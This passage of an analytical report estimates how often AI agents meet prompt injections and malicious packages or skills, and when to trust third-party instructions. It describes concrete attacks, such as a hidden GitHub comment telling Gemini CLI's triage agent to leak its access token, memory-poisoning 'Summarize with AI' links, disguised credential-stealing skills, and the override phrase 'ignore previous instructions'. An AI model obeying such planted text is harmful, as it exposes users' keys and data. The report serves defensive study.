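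1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n items are harmless. The table applies the formula to a service that runs 1,000 tasks a day and reads 100 pages for each. The last column uses the upper bound of one page in eight million for injections that contain destructive commands or try to steal data.

| Period | Pages read | Chance of meeting any injection | Chance of meeting a seriously harmful one, at most |
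|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 100 | 0.08% | 0.001% |
| One day | 100,000 | 55% | 1.2% |
| One year | 36.5 million | Near certainty (about 290 expected) | 99% (about 5 expected) |

The company that runs the agent should expect its service to encounter 0.8 injected pages a day, so a risk that one user can reasonably ignore is routine for the company.

Injected pages on the web cluster by site, but the formula treats each page the agent reads as independent. The affected hosts that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl have an average of 34 injected pages each. In an extreme case, the agent reads ten pages on every site it visits, and every page of an affected site has an injection. The service still meets 0.8 injected pages a day on average, but they arrive ten at a time, so its chance of meeting any on a given day falls from 55% to about 8%.

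Tasks also resemble each other. A recruiting service may read the same affected job board every morning, while a service that compares airline fares may go months without meeting an injection. The 55% average may fit neither. Exposure to malicious packages is clustered in time, because a takeover typically lasts a few hours. If a company's agents all install the newest version of the same library during a takeover, they all get the malware.

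### Weighting by what the agent uses

An agent's reading is a mixture, so its exposure per item is a weighted average of the rates in each kind of source:

exposure per item = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here each w is a source's share of what the agent reads, and each p is the rate of hostile items in that source. Suppose 99% of an agent's reading is random web pages and 1% is CVs. It then meets an average of about 108 injections per million items. CVs account for 93% of those injections, so a better estimate of the web's rate would hardly change the average.

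Weighting by popularity can raise or lower the rate. Injections are rarer on the 10,000 most visited domains, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites should meet fewer than eight per million. Khodayari and colleagues did not weight pages by visits, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Weighting by users raised the rate in the Chrome Web Store, where malicious extensions in the older census made up 4.1% of listings but had about 10% of users.

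Packages show both effects. Typosquats often have few downloads, but attackers who take over accounts usually choose popular packages. OpenSourceMalware puts Axios at 108.4 million downloads a week, so people and automated systems would have downloaded it about 1.9 million times during the three-hour attack in March. Some of those downloads were of clean older versions. Popular malicious packages became more common from late April, and OpenSourceMalware attributes 84% of those with over a million weekly downloads to TeamPCP, the group that attacked TanStack. A rate weighted by downloads can therefore change sharply when one group starts or stops its attacks.

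### How the agent finds an item

An agent's task affects which pages it reads. A shopping agent's searches lead it to shops and review sites, whose owners have a reason to plant promotional instructions. Search engines may help by favoring established sites, but the people who plant these instructions also try to raise their ranking. Google found one elaborate promotional injection that seemed to come from an automated tool for search engine optimization.

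Some instructions arrive through links. Microsoft describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Among AI-related links in email over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. When a user clicks one of these links, the assistant receives the company's text as the user's own message, so a count of the injected pages an agent reads would not include it.

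An agent installing packages is probably most at risk when it guesses a package's name. If the coding models that Churilov tested used all their invented names equally often, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would be a name that a stranger had since registered, and one in 50,000 would be a name that had carried known malware. These figures are rough because the models repeat some names far more than others. An agent that installs the exact versions already listed in a project's files avoids this risk almost entirely.

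### Attackers who choose their target

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. They looked for text that GitHub does not display but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

Almost no real project matches that average. Nineteen of the attacks (44%) were in projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Twenty-four (56%) addressed an agent that the project runs, most often one that sorts incoming issues. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, which shows the attacker had read the project's configuration first.

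One of the main targets was Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. In July 2026, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report about access keys with special characters. In a hidden comment, they instructed the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues to copy its GitHub access token, in disguised form, into a variable whose name resembled the agent's normal output.

GitHub numbers the items in a project in sequence, so we can estimate a rough rate of attacks for Gemini CLI. An attack in March was number 21573 and one in August was number 28901, and the census found three attacks among the 7,328 numbers after the March one. That is about one in 2,400, more than a thousand times the GitHub average of one in 3.3 million. This rate is too high to use as a forecast for large projects in general, because the project was picked for its attacks. But the GitHub average is plainly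 too low for the agent that sorts Gemini CLI's issues, because that agent has to read what strangers send.

An agent that only uses other people's projects mostly reads their READMEs, so its exposure is different. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in four of the two million most-starred projects, and two of the four were renamed copies of the other two. One README contained an instruction for any language model reading it to buy a particular cryptocurrency token.

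Attacks in issues also last much longer than package takeovers. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged, so an agent that searches old issues for a solution can meet them.

### Attacks that nobody counted

Every rate so far includes only the injections that a search found. If a search finds a share r of the injections, the true rate is the measured rate divided by r. If the search of Common Crawl found one in ten, the chance of a single task meeting an injection would rise from 0.08% to 0.8%. That is still small, but the service with 1,000 tasks a day would meet an average of eight injections a day and would almost never have a day without one.

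Nobody knows r for the web, but there is some indication from GitHub. Nakibly and Babo first searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases, using a list much like the one used on Common Crawl. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms and seven were real. Their search for hidden text, which ignores wording, confirmed 133 instructions to AI systems in June's new issues and code changes alone. The comparison is loose, because project owners wrote many of the 133 and the periods only partly overlap, but it suggests that a phrase search can miss most of the instructions present.

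The hidden-text search also leaves out attacks in plain sight, and the AI model that sorted its results labeled 11 of the 43 attacks as something milder, which people corrected after reading them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. Such a message may have neither a telltale phrase nor hidden text, so these counts may be most likely to miss the attacks that are most likely to work.

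### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of items whose rate an agent uses as its prior for a new item. Any item belongs to many groups, and their rates can differ enormously. Almost no web pages contain an override phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", but of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, reviewers confirmed 12,075 (43%) as real instructions to AI systems. An agent that notices such a phrase should therefore start from an estimate close to one in two instead of eight in a million.

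That is the chance of an injection of any kind, including pranks and notices against scraping. At most 151 of the 20,350 pages with a match, about one in 135, contained a request for something destructive or an attempt to steal data. A page with the phrase is tens of thousands of times more likely than a random page to contain a serious attack, but it still probably doesn't contain one.

Where a suspicious phrase appears matters as much as its wording. On GitHub, only 7 of the 123 candidates (6%) were confirmed as attacks on review, because developers constantly quote attacks in bug reports and tests. A coding agent that applied the web's 43% confirmation rate to GitHub would raise many false alarms.

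The GitHub census also shows how the probability changes as the class narrows:

| Reference class on GitHub | Share that were attacks |
|---|---|
| Any issue, code change or comment | One in 3.3 million |
| Items with hidden text | One in 114,000 |
| Items with hidden text confirmed as addressed to AI | One in 53 |
| Items that the second AI classifier labeled as attacks, after removal of template text | One in 32 |

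Even the third class is overwhelmingly harmless, because two thirds of the hidden text addressed to AI came from projects coordinating their own agents. For example, one project's agents post hidden notes to claim a task so that others will leave it alone.

New packages from unknown accounts are much riskier as a class than old, widely used ones, except when an attacker has taken over an established package.

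Account age is a poor guide to risk where attackers can easily get old accounts. Of the GitHub attacks from accounts that still exist, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack, and only two of 35 were less than a month old. Someone who buys an established browser extension also acquires its good history. A useful class is one that attackers can't easily join and that is large enough to give a stable rate. The rate for Gemini CLI is based on three attacks, so one more or one fewer would change it by a third.

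### What companies have published about deployed agents

The companies that run agents and mail services could measure exposure directly, but they have published very little data on it. In Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act with fewer approvals, Anthropic scans web pages, files and other tool outputs for injections before the agent reads them. OpenAI runs automated monitors that identify and block injection attacks on its users. In July 2026, Microsoft began rolling out a feature in its email security service that quarantines messages containing prompt injections. These systems presumably all produce counts, which would be more useful than another crawl.

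The most detailed public account covers email, and it shows that raw counts can overstate the amount of hostile content. Microsoft (2026) built a detector for invisible characters that can carry instructions AI models can read but people can't see. An early version flagged messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits were still harmless, such as traces left by email security software.

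The prompt injection detector flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day, but the messages Microsoft sampled contained no instructions to AI. They were phishing emails about business loans, and their senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get past spam filters. Microsoft doesn't report the total volume of mail or the number of confirmed injections, so we can't calculate an exposure rate from its account. The 50 memory prompts Microsoft found in links have the same limitation.

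Reports of actual harm don't show how often agents meet hostile content either. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that the software security organization OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. A small number of incidents could mean that agents rarely meet attacks, that they usually resist them, or that victims don't notice.

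A useful exposure figure would give the share of tasks in which an agent received a confirmed injection, separately for web pages, email and code. People would have to check the flagged items because, at eight injections per million pages, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every eight real cases.

An operator can also estimate an upper limit on its agents' exposure by checking a random sample of what they read. If a sample of n independent items contains no injections, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a service's rate is below eight per million would take about 375,000 clean pages, and more if many of them came from the same sites.

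## When is it worth following a third party's instruction?

An agent should follow a third party's instruction only if the probability that the instruction is hostile is below B/(B + L), where B is what the user gains from a harmless instruction and L is what the user loses from a hostile one. The threshold may be 50% for a formatting tip and 0.1% for a command that could expose a company's access keys. An agent can therefore reasonably take a site's advice about date formats while refusing to run its setup commands.

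This calculation treats the rate of hostile content as fixed. But attackers can change that rate, and they have more reason to attack when agents check less.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that ignoring an instruction gains and loses nothing. An agent that follows it gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so following pays when

(1 − p)B > pL

or, rearranged,

p < B / (B + L)

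A forum answer might recommend writing dates with the year first. Following it saves the user $1 of work if the advice is good and creates $1 of work if it was meant to cause trouble. (All dollar amounts in these examples are invented.) The threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Hardly any source is hostile that often, so the agent can follow the tip.

Suppose a setup command saves the user $10 of work if it is harmless and costs $10,000 if it steals the user's keys. The threshold is 10/10,010, or just under 0.1%, which is about the same as the lowest overall rate in the counts of malicious skills and a third of the rate on ClawHub at the end of May. At the ClawHub rate, running such a command from a skill would lose the user about $21 on average (a $10 gain minus an expected loss of $31). At the rate measured for skills.sh in March, it would gain the user almost $8, so changing only the registry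 reverses the decision.

Only the ratio of L to B matters, so each measured rate also implies a largest loss worth risking for a given gain:

| Item | Estimated share that is hostile | Largest loss worth risking for a $10 gain |
|---|---|---|
| New PyPI project | Up to 1 in 65 | $640 |
| Chrome extension | 1 in 280 to 1 in 620 | $2,800 to $6,200 |
| ClawHub skill, end of May | 1 in 327 | $3,300 |
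| skills.sh skill, March | 1 in 4,400 | $44,000 |
| Any available PyPI package | 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 19,000 | $45,000 to $190,000 |

These limits are probably too generous, since most of the rates leave out undetected malware. The table omits web pages because their rate is the hostile share of all pages, which is much lower than the hostile share of pages that contain instructions to an AI system.

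A single command can also be riskier than the rate for one package suggests, because it may install many packages. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, installing an average npm package means trusting 79 others. To keep the risk of the whole installation below 0.1%, the average risk per package has to be below about one in 80,000. Many installations will meet that standard, because the packages that others depend on are mostly old and widely used.

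The gain B is easy to overestimate because it should count only what the instruction adds over the next best option. If the agent could find the same setup steps in the official documentation with a dollar's worth of effort, following the stranger's version gains $1 instead of $10, and the threshold falls to 0.01%. The loss L may also need adjusting. A company that runs thousands of tasks can rely on averages, but a user who would be ruined by losing $10,000 should set L higher than $10,000.

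### Evidence from the instruction itself

The action an instruction requests is evidence about who wrote it. The agent can use the odds form of Bayes' rule, introduced earlier, to calculate how much that evidence should change its belief about the author.

Suppose that one in a million instructions on troubleshooting pages is hostile, and that an agent finds an instruction on one of these pages to send the project's .env file, which usually holds passwords and access keys, to an unrelated address. Assume that 40% of hostile instructions and one in 10,000 harmless ones are requests for secrets like this one. The likelihood ratio is then 4,000, which raises the probability of hostility from one in a million to 0.4%. That is four times the threshold for the setup command, so the agent shouldn't obey even when hostile instructions are this rare. If one in 10,000 instructions were hostile, the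 probability would be 29%.

Both percentages behind that ratio are assumptions. The 40% is at least realistic for skills, since Etteib and colleagues found that 35 of 82 skills with a hidden malicious purpose (43%) were built mainly to steal credentials. Nobody has measured how often harmless instructions make such a request, and the answer depends heavily on that rate. If one in 2,500 harmless instructions did, the probability would only just reach the 0.1% threshold.

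*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) found install scripts, which npm ran automatically at the time, in 93.9% of 3,635 malicious packages but only 2.2% of about 1.5 million packages overall. An install script multiplied the odds that a package was malicious by about 43. If one package in 10,000 is malicious, one with an install script has about a 0.4% chance of being malicious. It is still almost certainly harmless, but the script raises its risk from well below the setup command's threshold to well above it.

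The researchers then searched the install scripts for words they had seen in malicious ones, such as curl, a program that downloads files, and /etc/passwd, a file that lists a computer's user accounts. Of the 74 packages with such words, 11 (15%) were malicious. Each step narrowed the group and raised the probability that a package was malicious, but most of the remaining packages were still harmless.

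The ratio of 43 is probably too high today, because npm has stopped running install scripts by default and some attackers use other files. It may also have been too high in 2021, if packages with install scripts were easier for npm's staff to catch.

Data from Liu and colleagues give a rougher ratio for skills. Of their 157 malicious skills, 107 (68%) collected credentials or read files that store them. Only 4.4% of all skills matched any of the study's suspicious patterns, so at most about 4.4% of harmless skills can have matched the credential patterns. Dividing 68% by 4.4% gives a ratio of at least 15. But the researchers tested only skills that had matched a pattern, and a single actor made more than half of the malicious ones, so the 68% may not hold for malicious skills in general.

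The skill ratio is far below the 4,000 assumed for the .env file because many useful programs need a key, for example to fetch a weather forecast. Few need to send that key to an unrelated address. An agent therefore learns much more from where a program would send a secret than from whether it reads one.

The wording of an instruction is weaker evidence, since an attacker can choose it freely. *MalSkillBench* explains that a malicious skill runs while the agent is busy with a user's task, so its author can present theft as part of the work. The author can call reading passwords "authentication setup" and collecting files "context synchronization". A skill's name is no better as evidence, since one malicious skill that Liu and colleagues found was called math-calculator and gave an outsider control of the user's machine.

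An agent can also misjudge an item with several warning signs if it multiplies their likelihood ratios, because multiplying is valid only if the signs occur independently among hostile items and among harmless ones. Among the malicious skills Liu and colleagues studied, those that collected credentials had more than twice the odds of also sending data to an outside server. The researchers treat this combination as a sign of intent, but they calculated the association only among malicious skills, and harmless tools for cloud services may combine the two just as often.

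### When a check pays for itself

Before following an instruction, an agent can often check it, for example by scanning a package or asking the user. Suppose a check costs k, catches a share d of hostile instructions and wrongly rejects a share f of harmless ones. Compared with following everything, it prevents an average loss of pdL. In return, the user pays k and loses the benefit of the harmless instructions that the check rejects, which averages (1 − p)fB. The check pays when

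pdL > k + (1 − p)fB

In the setup command example, an agent could run a check that costs 50 cents, catches 90% of hostile commands and rejects 5% of harmless ones. If 0.3% of commands are hostile, the check prevents an average loss of $27 per command and costs $1, half for the check itself and half for the harmless commands it rejects. Averaged over all commands, following every one would lose about $20 per command, while following only those that pass would gain about $6.

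At a rate of 0.3%, though, an agent without a check should refuse the command, which gains and loses nothing. The fair comparison is therefore between $6 and zero. Using both comparisons gives a range of probabilities in which the check is worthwhile:

- Below about one in 9,000, the agent should follow the command without checking.
- Between one in 9,000 and one in 112, it should check, then follow the command if it passes.
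- Above one in 112, it should refuse without checking, because too many hostile commands would pass.

The estimates for PyPI packages range from one in 4,500 to one in 19,000, so they fall on both sides of the lower limit. For the formatting tip, a 50-cent check isn't worth the money at any rate of hostility, because there is too little to lose.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of limits for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment when a disease is very unlikely, treat without further tests when it is very likely, and test in between. Outside that middle range, a test cannot change what the doctor should do, so it is not worth doing even if it is cheap.

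Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* points out a flaw in this method that also applies to agents. The method treats a test's detection and error rates as fixed, but many tests produce a score, and the user decides how high it must be to count as positive. Ignoring that choice leads to too little testing.

Suppose one package in 19,000 is malicious and running a scan costs 10 cents. If the scan flags 90% of malicious packages (d) and 5% of harmless ones (f), it prevents an average loss of 47 cents but costs 60 cents including false alarms, so it isn't worth running. If the operator sets a stricter cutoff that flags only 60% of malicious packages and 0.1% of harmless ones, the scan prevents a loss of 32 cents and costs 11 cents. It is then worth running, even though it misses 40% of malicious packages instead of 10%.

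### Instructions outside the user's request

This applies only to instructions that serve what the user asked for. Suppose an agent is asked only to explain why the shop's orders page crashes, and it reads a forum answer that recommends installing another date library. The agent should report the advice but leave the program alone, because the owner did not ask for any changes. This holds even if the library is safe, switching is a good idea, and the formula supports it.

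A low rate of attacks does not give the forum's author authority over the owner's program. If the owner had asked the agent to fix the crash in whatever way works best, the agent could use the threshold to help decide whose advice to use.

### What happens when attackers respond

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts two decisions. Someone without an umbrella who stays home because rain is likely faces a problem of probability, since the weather doesn't react. A driver deciding whether to speed when the police may be patrolling is playing a game against people who also make choices. Tsebelis calls it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" to treat a rational opponent like the weather. An agent that stops checking packages because few of them are malicious makes this mistake if attackers notice and respond.

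Game theorists study such situations as inspection games. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The other side may tamper with the items to make a violation harder to find. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir survey later uses of the idea in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

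*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard inspection game, in which an employee can work or shirk and an employer can pay to inspect. An employee caught shirking loses the wage. If the employer always inspected, the employee would always work and the inspections would be a waste, but without any inspections the employee would always shirk. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably, and the employee shirks with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the wage.

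The same reasoning works for an agent and an attacker. Suppose that a hostile item costs the attacker c to produce and earns G if an agent follows it unchecked. To keep the formulas simple, suppose also that a check catches every hostile item and never rejects a harmless one. The payoffs are:

| | The item is hostile | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks | Agent's user loses k, attacker loses c | User gains B − k, attacker gets nothing |
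| The agent follows without checking | User loses L, attacker gains G − c | User gains B, attacker gets nothing |

The agent is indifferent between checking and not checking when the cost of a check equals the average loss it prevents, so that k = pL. The attacker is indifferent when the average gain equals the cost of an attack. If u is the share of actions that agents leave unchecked, this happens when uG = c. Neither side can then do better by changing its behavior alone, so the game settles at

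p = k/L and u = c/G

If a check costs 50 cents and the possible loss is $10,000, one item in 20,000 is hostile. If an attack costs $1 and a successful one earns $1,000, agents leave only one action in 1,000 unchecked.

Attacks are rare in this example because agents check almost everything. If agents concluded from the low rate that checking is a waste and stopped, every attack would succeed and earn $999, so attackers would produce more. Once more than one item in 20,000 is hostile, checking is worthwhile again. Agents resume, attacks start losing money, and the rate falls. An agent can therefore use a measured rate to predict how often it will meet attacks while everyone behaves as they do now, but not how often it would meet them if everyone stopped checking.

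One small user who stops checking has almost no effect on attackers' earnings, but a company whose model makes the same choice for millions of users can change those earnings substantially, so it has much less reason to treat today's rate of hostile content as fixed.

Oddly, the formulas also imply that the share of hostile items depends only on the agent's costs, k and L, while the attacker's costs affect only how much agents check. If an attacker who is caught also loses an account worth $99, attacks break even when agents leave 9% of actions unchecked instead of 0.1%. Agents can then check less, but the share of hostile items stays at one in 20,000. Tsebelis similarly argues that heavier penalties reduce policing rather than crime. Cheaper checks do reduce the hostile share, because they make it worthwhile for agents to look for rarer attacks.

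This balance can fail when checks are imperfect. If a check misses 10% of hostile items, the attacker in the example earns an average of $99 per item even when agents check every one. Attacks stop paying only if the check misses fewer than one in 1,000. When attacks cost so little compared with what they earn, checking more often can't deter them without better checks, higher attack costs or smaller gains.

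### Do real attackers follow incentives?

Google attributes the crudeness of the injections in its web scan partly to cost and benefit. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and even AI systems that obeyed an injection often failed to carry out the harmful action. Google expects more and better attacks because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs. In the game's terms, c is falling and G is rising, so agents can safely leave fewer actions unchecked than before. The 32% rise that Google measured is only weak evidence for this account.

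ClawHub is a clearer example of what the game would predict. When almost anyone could publish there, one group flooded the registry with malicious uploads. The malicious share fell after ClawHub began scanning uploads, although the registry's growth explains much of that drop.

Attackers have also put little effort into each skill, which makes sense if simple attacks still work. *MalSkillBench* found that most malicious skills from ClawHub used methods already known from malicious packages. Only 10 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues collected combined at least five techniques with efforts to hide them. Attackers put in more effort when the potential gain is larger, as with the GitHub attacks written for the agents of particular well-known companies.

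Other evidence shows that attackers do not always take an opportunity. Almost nobody registered the invented package names on Churilov's public list, although registering one costs almost nothing. Either the gain was too small, since agents rarely install packages with these names without checking them, or attackers did not know about the list, although the game assumes that they do.

Laboratory experiments can test the theory more exactly, though not with real attackers. Nosenzo and colleagues had 17 pairs of people play the inspection game for at least 70 rounds. The theory predicted that employees would shirk 75% of the time and employers would inspect 75% of the time. Employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only 46% of the time.

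Shirking fell to 29% in another version, where employers could pay to impose an extra punishment after an inspection. The one-round theory predicts no effect, because a purely selfish employer would never pay for this. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to the oversight of AI systems, summarizes other experiments with a similar result. In them, heavier penalties reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but also changed offenders' behavior more than predicted.

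Bans and prosecutions therefore seem likely to prevent some attacks, despite the prediction that they only reduce checking. The effect could be smaller for hostile content than in the laboratory, because the participants faced the same partner in every round, whereas a banned attacker can often return under another name.

### Where the simple game goes wrong

Soon after Tsebelis published his argument, other political scientists objected to it. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues that the game should repeat, because people who meet again can react to what happened before. The exchange also covers whether two players are enough.

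A malicious skill can be more profitable when more agents encounter it, because the attacker pays to make it only once and a registry can deliver it to many agents. Suppose a skill costs $50 to make, 1,000 agents encounter it, and the attacker earns $100 from each agent that follows it without checking. If agents don't share what they find, the attack is profitable as long as they leave more than one action in 2,000 unchecked.

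Now suppose the first agent to check the skill reports it, and the registry removes it at once. The attacker then earns money only from agents that used the skill before the report, so the attack is profitable only if agents leave more than a third of their actions unchecked. Sharing results makes each check far more valuable, but the benefit depends on fast removal, since the attacker gains more victims every hour the skill stays available.

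The simple game also assumes that both sides choose at the same time. Avenhaus and colleagues cover the case where an inspector announces a policy first and commits to it. If a registry commits to checking slightly more than the break-even share of uploads, a rational attacker gives up because attacks lose money. The hostile share can then fall below k/L, even to almost zero. But someone has to keep paying for checks that find almost nothing, and attacks would resume if the checks stopped because the content looked clean. A registry that scans every upload automatically can keep this commitment more easily than a user who decides case by case.

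Many people who write hostile text don't do it for money. Much of what the web searches found was pranks and protests, and checking will not discourage someone who only wants to annoy AI companies. The formulas apply at most to hostile content produced for profit. Even for that content, the rate jumps when one large group starts or stops, so it doesn't settle at a steady value.

The losses and detection rates also change over time. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that engineers can't solve prompt injection once and move on, because attacks keep evolving. An attacker who learns what a scanner looks for can lower d without making the attack less harmful. An operator that measured a 90% detection rate last year may now be using the wrong threshold.

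More detailed models include some of these complications but lose the simple formulas. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) describes a game on a network of AI agents in which one compromised agent can infect others through the text it sends them. The defender can audit an agent, give it new instructions, reset it or cut it off, but an audit gives only an uncertain signal. An agent that has received an injection may still finish its normal work, so the user sees nothing wrong. Audits in this game detect an attack more easily when its goal is more valuable, which gives attackers a reason to prefer small thefts. The game has to be solved through repeated computer simulations, and the result depends on how the researchers set the payoffs, just as k/L depends on two amounts that few operators have measured.

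## What does too much trust cost?

Suppose an agent reads 100 random web pages with access to a key whose theft would cost its user $10,000. If the agent obeys about 3% of hostile instructions, the user loses about a third of a cent per task on average. This estimate multiplies the number of hostile instructions the agent reads by the share it obeys and the user's loss each time it obeys one. The number of hostile instructions is the least well known of these, and in some kinds of work it is thousands of times higher than on random web pages. The estimate leaves out biased summaries and recommendations, which the user may never notice.

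### How often current models obey

Anthropic compared several models in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests it ran before releasing the model. The security company Gray Swan ran the main prompt injection test, which has 37 scenarios where the agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making a payment.

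The last two rows of the table come from an earlier and different test, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen.

| Model | Setting | Protection specific to injections | Success in one attempt | Success within many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Code, tools, computer use | Off | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
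| Claude Opus 5 | Code, tools, computer use | Off | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Code, tools, computer use | Off | 0.6% | 6.5% within 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Code, tools, computer use | Unknown | – | 9.2% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | On | – | 57.1% within 200 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the other companies' models. Against most of the rest, the attacker succeeded 24% to 53% of the time when given 15 attempts.

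Fable 5.1's coding result partly reflects the performance of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Gray Swan turned off the protections against prompt injection but left on Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, which passed work to the older model in about half of the coding trials. The two models did about equally well, with one successful attack in 1,653 trials for Opus 4.8 and four in 5,471 for Fable 5.1. With only five successes in total, the true rate could easily be half or twice the measured one.

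The attacks were also fixed in advance. Anthropic left out models that the competitions had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. The 0.1% therefore applies to an attacker who reuses text written for other models. An attacker who studied Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

In the competitions themselves, people could adapt their attacks. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes one in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, or almost 600 per participant. Every model failed against some of them. According to Auton AI News' *Agent Vulnerability Indirect Prompt Injection Competition Insights*, success rates reached 8.5%. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to a summary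 of Anthropic's Fable 5 system card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026).

A model's vulnerability to attack can depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. Fable 5.1's failures were mostly in computer use, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

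Safeguards make the most difference for weaker models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a browser succeeded 80% of the time without safeguards and 7% with them. For a later model, Mythos Preview, safeguards reduced the rate from one in 148 to none. No successes in 148 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, by the 3/n rule from the discussion of exposure.

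OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, while an indirect attack arrives in an email, web page, file or tool response. Only the indirect rate is relevant to third-party content, and it is far higher, so a headline robustness figure based on direct attacks can mislead. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for the next version, which imply that 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones, or about one in 35, succeeded.

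OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so their figures of 2.87% and 0.1% don't show that one model is 29 times safer than the other. Old tests are also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an AI model trained to find attacks, reports that the company's latest models score near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests. Such a score may show only that the attacks are out of date.

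Both companies released newer models in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and these rates may not apply to them. Newer models don't always score better. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use safety tests.

### One attempt and many

The earlier exposure formula also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. For Opus 5, s is 0.4%, so the formula gives 5.8% within 15 attempts, fairly close to the measured 4.8%. For Opus 4.6, s is 17.8%, so the formula gives 86% within ten attempts and near certainty long before 200, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%.

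The formula fails for Opus 4.6 because the attempts were not independent. Attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed in all 200 attempts in others. An operator therefore can't calculate the risk from a persistent attacker from the single-attempt rate alone, and has to measure it by testing repeated attempts.

The relevant rate depends on how the attacker reaches the agent. Someone who plants text on a web page usually gets one try at each agent that visits. Someone who can keep sending messages to the same support address gets many tries, and can change the wording after each failure if the agent's replies show what happened.

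An attacker can also try once on each of many users, as in Anthropic's example of the same email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, one agent in the thousand obeys on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The 63% figure again assumes that the attempts are independent. If all thousand agents run the same model, an email that works on one may work on most of them, so the attacker would usually get no victims and occasionally get hundreds.

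### Why these percentages are not rates of harm

A benchmark measures how an agent responds once it encounters an attack. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's percentages, which are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. The difference is large on the open web. If at most one page in eight million contains a seriously harmful injection of the kind that searches can find, a model that obeys 2.87% of them would do so at most once in about 280 million pages.

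Even that may be too pessimistic, because most injections on real pages are crude and models seldom obeyed them in tests, whereas Gray Swan selected attacks that worked. Products also add protections that the benchmark leaves out. In Claude Code's auto mode, one system inspects what the agent reads and another can block dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

In other respects, the benchmarks understate the danger, because they count only harmful actions caused by injected instructions. An agent can also harm its user by believing a false claim, as the agent that overpaid a refund by $175 did. An agent that installs a hijacked package may have been following only the user's instructions.

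### Cases of actual harm

There are still few documented cases of an agent's trust harming somebody. The clearest is the attack on Cline, described earlier, in which the company's AI workflow trusted the text of a bug report and users' machines then trusted the unauthorized release.

Cline lost control of its own release, but its users also bore some of the harm. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore trust outside text too much.

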